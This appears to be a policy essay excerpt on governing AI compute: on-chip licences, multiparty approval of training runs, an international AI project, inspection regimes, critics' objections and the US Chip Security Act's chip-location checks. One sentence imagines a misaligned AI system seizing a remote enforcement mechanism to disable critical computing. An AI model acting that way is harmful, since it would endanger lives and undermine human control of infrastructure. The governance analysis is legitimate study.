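A sealed test protects a developer's data no matter what the test checks for. The trusted cluster that confirms a model was never trained on cyberattack code could also confirm that it was never trained on banned political writing. Better privacy technology might make an abusive rule easier to impose, since companies would have one less reason to resist it. The power to write and enforce the rules therefore needs separate limits.

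Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to give someone that power. They stress that enforcement built into hardware is highly speculative, because nobody has shown that it would work or withstand attack.

### A licence inside the chip

In remote enforcement, a small extra processor on each AI chip would hold a signed digital certificate. The regulator would renew it periodically, and the manufacturer could run the system from day to day. If the certificate expired or turned out to be false, the chip would stop or slow down. New firmware could change the permitted uses. The mechanism would stay on the chip even if the chip moved to another country or changed owners.

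Such a licence could be more precise than an export ban, and officials could enforce it immediately, without a court order. But the owner would then lose the use of the chip before any hearing. If licences lapse by default, an official can shut someone down by not renewing the licence, which leaves the owner no order to appeal against.

The manufacturer would gain power too. Sastry and colleagues note that chipmakers could use the mechanism to enforce their own terms of service automatically. Nvidia supplies most of the chips, so it could shut down a data centre over a contract dispute. A domestic owner could turn to the courts or the legislature, but a foreign owner would depend on another country's government, and its main recourse would be to buy elsewhere. Export bans already carry that risk, because they encourage countries to build supply chains that American regulators can't reach.

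Criminals, hostile states or a misaligned AI system could also take over a remote enforcement mechanism and disable computing that other people depend on, causing large financial losses or endangering lives. Sastry and colleagues would consider remote enforcement only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and only for a narrow set of cases in which speed matters.

They also discuss building a limit on connections into the chips themselves, like the one Scher and Thiergart proposed for data centres. This would need no remote off switch, but somebody would still have to decide who may buy chips without the limit.

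### Sharing the start switch

Multiparty control would divide the decision to begin a training run among several parties, such as a regulator, independent auditors and an international body. The chips would start work only after every party had signed the job cryptographically. Nuclear weapons have a similar safeguard, the permissive action link, which requires several authorised people to unlock the weapon.

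The comparison with nuclear weapons makes the proposal look somewhat better than it is. Refusing to unlock a nuclear weapon is nearly always safe, but most training runs are harmless, and wrongly refusing one has real drawbacks. Sastry and colleagues recognise that shared control stops one reckless developer from imposing a risk on everybody but also gives each party with a veto enormous power over technical progress. They cite research on political systems in which so many groups can block a decision that useful projects stall.

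How far this happens depends on how many signatures a run needs. Suppose five parties vote independently and each approves a harmless run 95% of the time:

| Signatures needed | Chance that a harmless run passes | Parties needed to block a run | Parties that must err or collude to pass a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 77% | 1 | 5 |
| 4 of 5 | 98% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 3 | 3 |

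Under the unanimity rule in the 2024 proposal, nearly a quarter of harmless runs would be blocked. Requiring only four of the five signatures would prevent any single party from blocking a run, but would reduce safety modestly. The calculation assumes that the parties are independent. If one government appoints all five, it controls the outcome under any of these rules.

Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which could let the voters judge a run without exposing the developer's secrets. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer might prove, for example, that a planned run stays within a limit, though a hostile voter could still refuse to sign.

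### One international project

A joint project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, could go further and train the most advanced models itself, on a large shared cluster that member countries would pay for. Alternatively, it could limit itself to safety research or to public goods such as medicine. Rivals have funded joint projects before, and the United States, China and Russia all help to fund ITER, an experimental fusion reactor.

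Sastry and colleagues see a case for a shared international AI project on grounds of legitimacy, since a private company that builds very powerful AI makes decisions for people who never chose it. A project whose members were accountable democracies from every region would have a better claim to make those decisions. It could also pause if a member raised a serious safety concern. Members could build trust by raising their contributions in steps, because a country that puts most of its resources into the shared project has less left for a secret one.

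The project's power would depend largely on who received the finished models. If the project offered them only as an online service, it could cut off anyone it chose. It could instead give the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which would spread control but give thieves more places to steal the weights from. It could also publish the weights once better models had made them less dangerous, though outsiders would then always be behind.

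The paper warns that such a project could be "one of the most radical expansions of the power of international organizations" in history. In the worst case, an oppressive or illegitimate government could gain a monopoly on the technology. The paper adds that there is no agreement on how to govern the project, and that existing proposals may not provide a satisfactory answer. Members' main check would be to withhold money, which gives the largest funders the most influence. The organisation would also be supervising its own work, whereas a regulator that doesn't develop AI can at least judge a developer from outside.

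### Safeguards and a government that ignores them

Sastry and colleagues would reserve preventive controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, and leave the rest to fines and damages. They want regulators to review the controls at least yearly, and they want the law to limit which controls a regulator may use, what information it may request and whom it may regulate. They also recommend public comment on draft rules, judicial review, advisory boards, whistle-blower protection and public reports. The regulator would have inspectors general and consumer advocates on its staff.

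These measures should help against a careless regulator, or one that industry has captured. Most of them would do little to stop a government that wanted to abuse the system. The paper includes harm to national security among its examples of harms that justify prevention, and national security is also the reason an abusive government would be most likely to give. The regulator would conduct the yearly review itself, advisory boards can only advise, and a government that controls appointments can choose friendly inspectors. Whistle-blowers and public reports can expose abuse, but voters, courts or other countries then have to act on it.

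Independent courts that enforce clear legal limits are the strongest of these protections, but many governments do not have them. Even where they exist, a legislature can change the law, and a government that wanted to suppress dissent would probably remove the legal limits early.

Leaving a dangerous function out of the hardware would slow such a government down more. If chips can report their location but can't be shut down remotely, a new government has to replace or reprogram them before it can use remote shutdown against anyone. This would only delay the government, and the delay would be shorter if the manufacturer can add functions through firmware.

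### Monitoring companies, and the question of consent

If nobody monitors the chips, the companies that own them decide alone how to use them. Shavit argues that inspections would make those companies answerable to the public, which otherwise has to trust what they say about their training runs. Inspections could also help companies that want to be careful. A developer may skip expensive safety work for fear that a rival will skip it. If all developers can verify that the others follow the same rule, they can do the work without that fear.

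The inspector must also be accountable. Shavit cites the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. A company that opens its records to its own government gets no comparable right to inspect the government's chips. If the law exempts military and intelligence data centres, monitoring will limit the power of companies but not the growth of the state's own AI programme.

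The same difference undermines Shavit's claim that the scheme is "fundamentally non-coercive". The claim is right in a narrow technical sense, because the firmware records what a chip does without blocking it, and an owner who turns inspectors away still has working chips. (This would not hold for the variant in which a server must approve code before it runs.) But refusal would count as a sign of guilt, so an innocent owner protecting a secret would look the same as a cheat.

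A large state might accept that suspicion and refuse anyway. A small country that imports all its chips would find it harder to refuse, because the countries that make the chips would run the supply-chain checks and could stop selling to it. A company regulated by its own government has hardly any choice, particularly if the rules include compulsory approval of training runs, as Shavit suggests they might. It can comply, stop training large models or try to leave the country.

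### Critics who start from different fears

Howard argues that licensing would entrench the advantage of the few who have full access to AI models. People who have a model's weights can study it and retrain it for any purpose, while everybody else can use only the product that the owner decides to sell. If AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing expect, this advantage will be worth even more. The argument is much stronger against licences than against reporting duties, which do not by themselves prevent anyone from training or publishing a model.

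Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, argued in June 2023 that global control of AI may be the greater danger. This objection applies most to the joint project and a worldwide approval system, because a developer that fell out with a global authority would have nowhere else to go. It applies less to a national reporting rule.

The AI Now Institute in New York and IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy group, start from the fact that a few corporations and countries already dominate computing power. From that perspective, a weak regulator can be as worrying as a strong one. The public may learn more about the dominant companies from inspections, but inspections don't change who owns the chips. Competition law and publicly owned computing would address ownership more directly, without requiring anyone to read training transcripts.

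Sastry and colleagues cite Howard and Thierer, and accept that centralised control carries serious risks to privacy and political freedom. They write that the few companies that already dominate computing do not seem to use that position for political or ideological ends, but might in future, much as social media platforms can influence what people say. They do not settle who should hold the new authority, or how to take it away from a holder who abuses it. Their safeguards depend on some institution remaining strong enough to enforce them.

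### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, now before the US Congress, would put a limited form of monitoring into law. It aims to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China by checking where exported chips are. One of its supporters, Democratic Representative Bill Foster, originally planned a broader bill. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, the bill he was planning in May 2025 would have both tracked chips and required an on-chip licence, without which a chip could not start up.

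The bill that Foster went on to co-sponsor concentrates on location. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, as wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records. A detailed later version is the one that its sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the annual defence bill in June. It would let the Commerce Department choose among several ways of checking that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination:

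- Auditors could visit the approved site and count the chips.
- An American company, or another that the department considers reliable, could periodically confirm that it still has them all.
- A trusted server at a known place could exchange messages with the chip and estimate its distance from the delay.
- The department could accept another method that gives it enough confidence.

The third method, often called a ping, relies on the speed of light. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back. A late reply proves much less, because the network may be slow or the owner may have switched the chip off. This is a good reason to keep location checks separate from any power to disable chips. An automatic shutdown would punish an honest owner for a bad connection, whereas an inspector can ask the owner to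 explain the failed check.

Huizenga's text largely keeps them separate. It states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area). This is weaker than a ban, because the same passage preserves the department's other enforcement powers, and the department could later require "enhanced" mechanisms after studying ways to prevent unauthorised use. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* pointed out that an earlier Senate version went further by ordering a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of covered chips.

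The June text exempts chips inside the United States and chips not meant for AI data centres, so it would give the US government no new information about American developers at home. Foreign buyers would bear the burden. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. That discretion could spare reliable customers unnecessary checks, but an official could also use it to favour friends.

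One of industry's two objections is that the checks may not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster gave a different account in November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). He said Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on H100s.

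The other objection is about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism could locate chips in sensitive American and allied systems, or disable them. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote publicly that the company's chips do not have kill switches and should not. This is consistent with what Foster reports, because a company that can locate its chips can still refuse to build an off switch. Evidence that location checks are feasible does not answer the security objection to remote shutdown.

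Some critics find the bill too weak. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman also wants the record of chips and users to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty on AI. Governments would then control AI training with a list that Congress created to catch smugglers. Supporters of a treaty may welcome this, but an assessment of the bill's risks should include such later uses.

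The bill includes some of the safeguards that Sastry and colleagues recommend. The department would have to consult the public, report to Congress and give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity in any enhanced mechanism. Judicial review is a notable gap, because Huizenga's text carries over the procedures of existing export control law. That law, in the version printed in Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024), exempts most of the department's decisions from the general federal statutes on rulemaking and court review. A company that believed the department had singled it out could not challenge the decision by the ordinary route, though it might still bring a constitutional claim. The 1979 export law also shielded such decisions from that kind of review, and the National Academies noted that it was the only major export control statute to do so.

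The bill may soon become law. In November it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the defence package, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip-export bills. Negotiators had not released the final text as of 4 December, so the limits on disabling chips could still change.

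Nvidia has started checking chip locations without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their own chips across data centres. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that by the end of November 2026 Nvidia was requiring specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software to prove where their chips are. A new head of compliance will report to Nvidia's chief executive and board. None of the bill's public safeguards applies to this arrangement, and a cloud company that objects can complain to Nvidia or look for another supplier.
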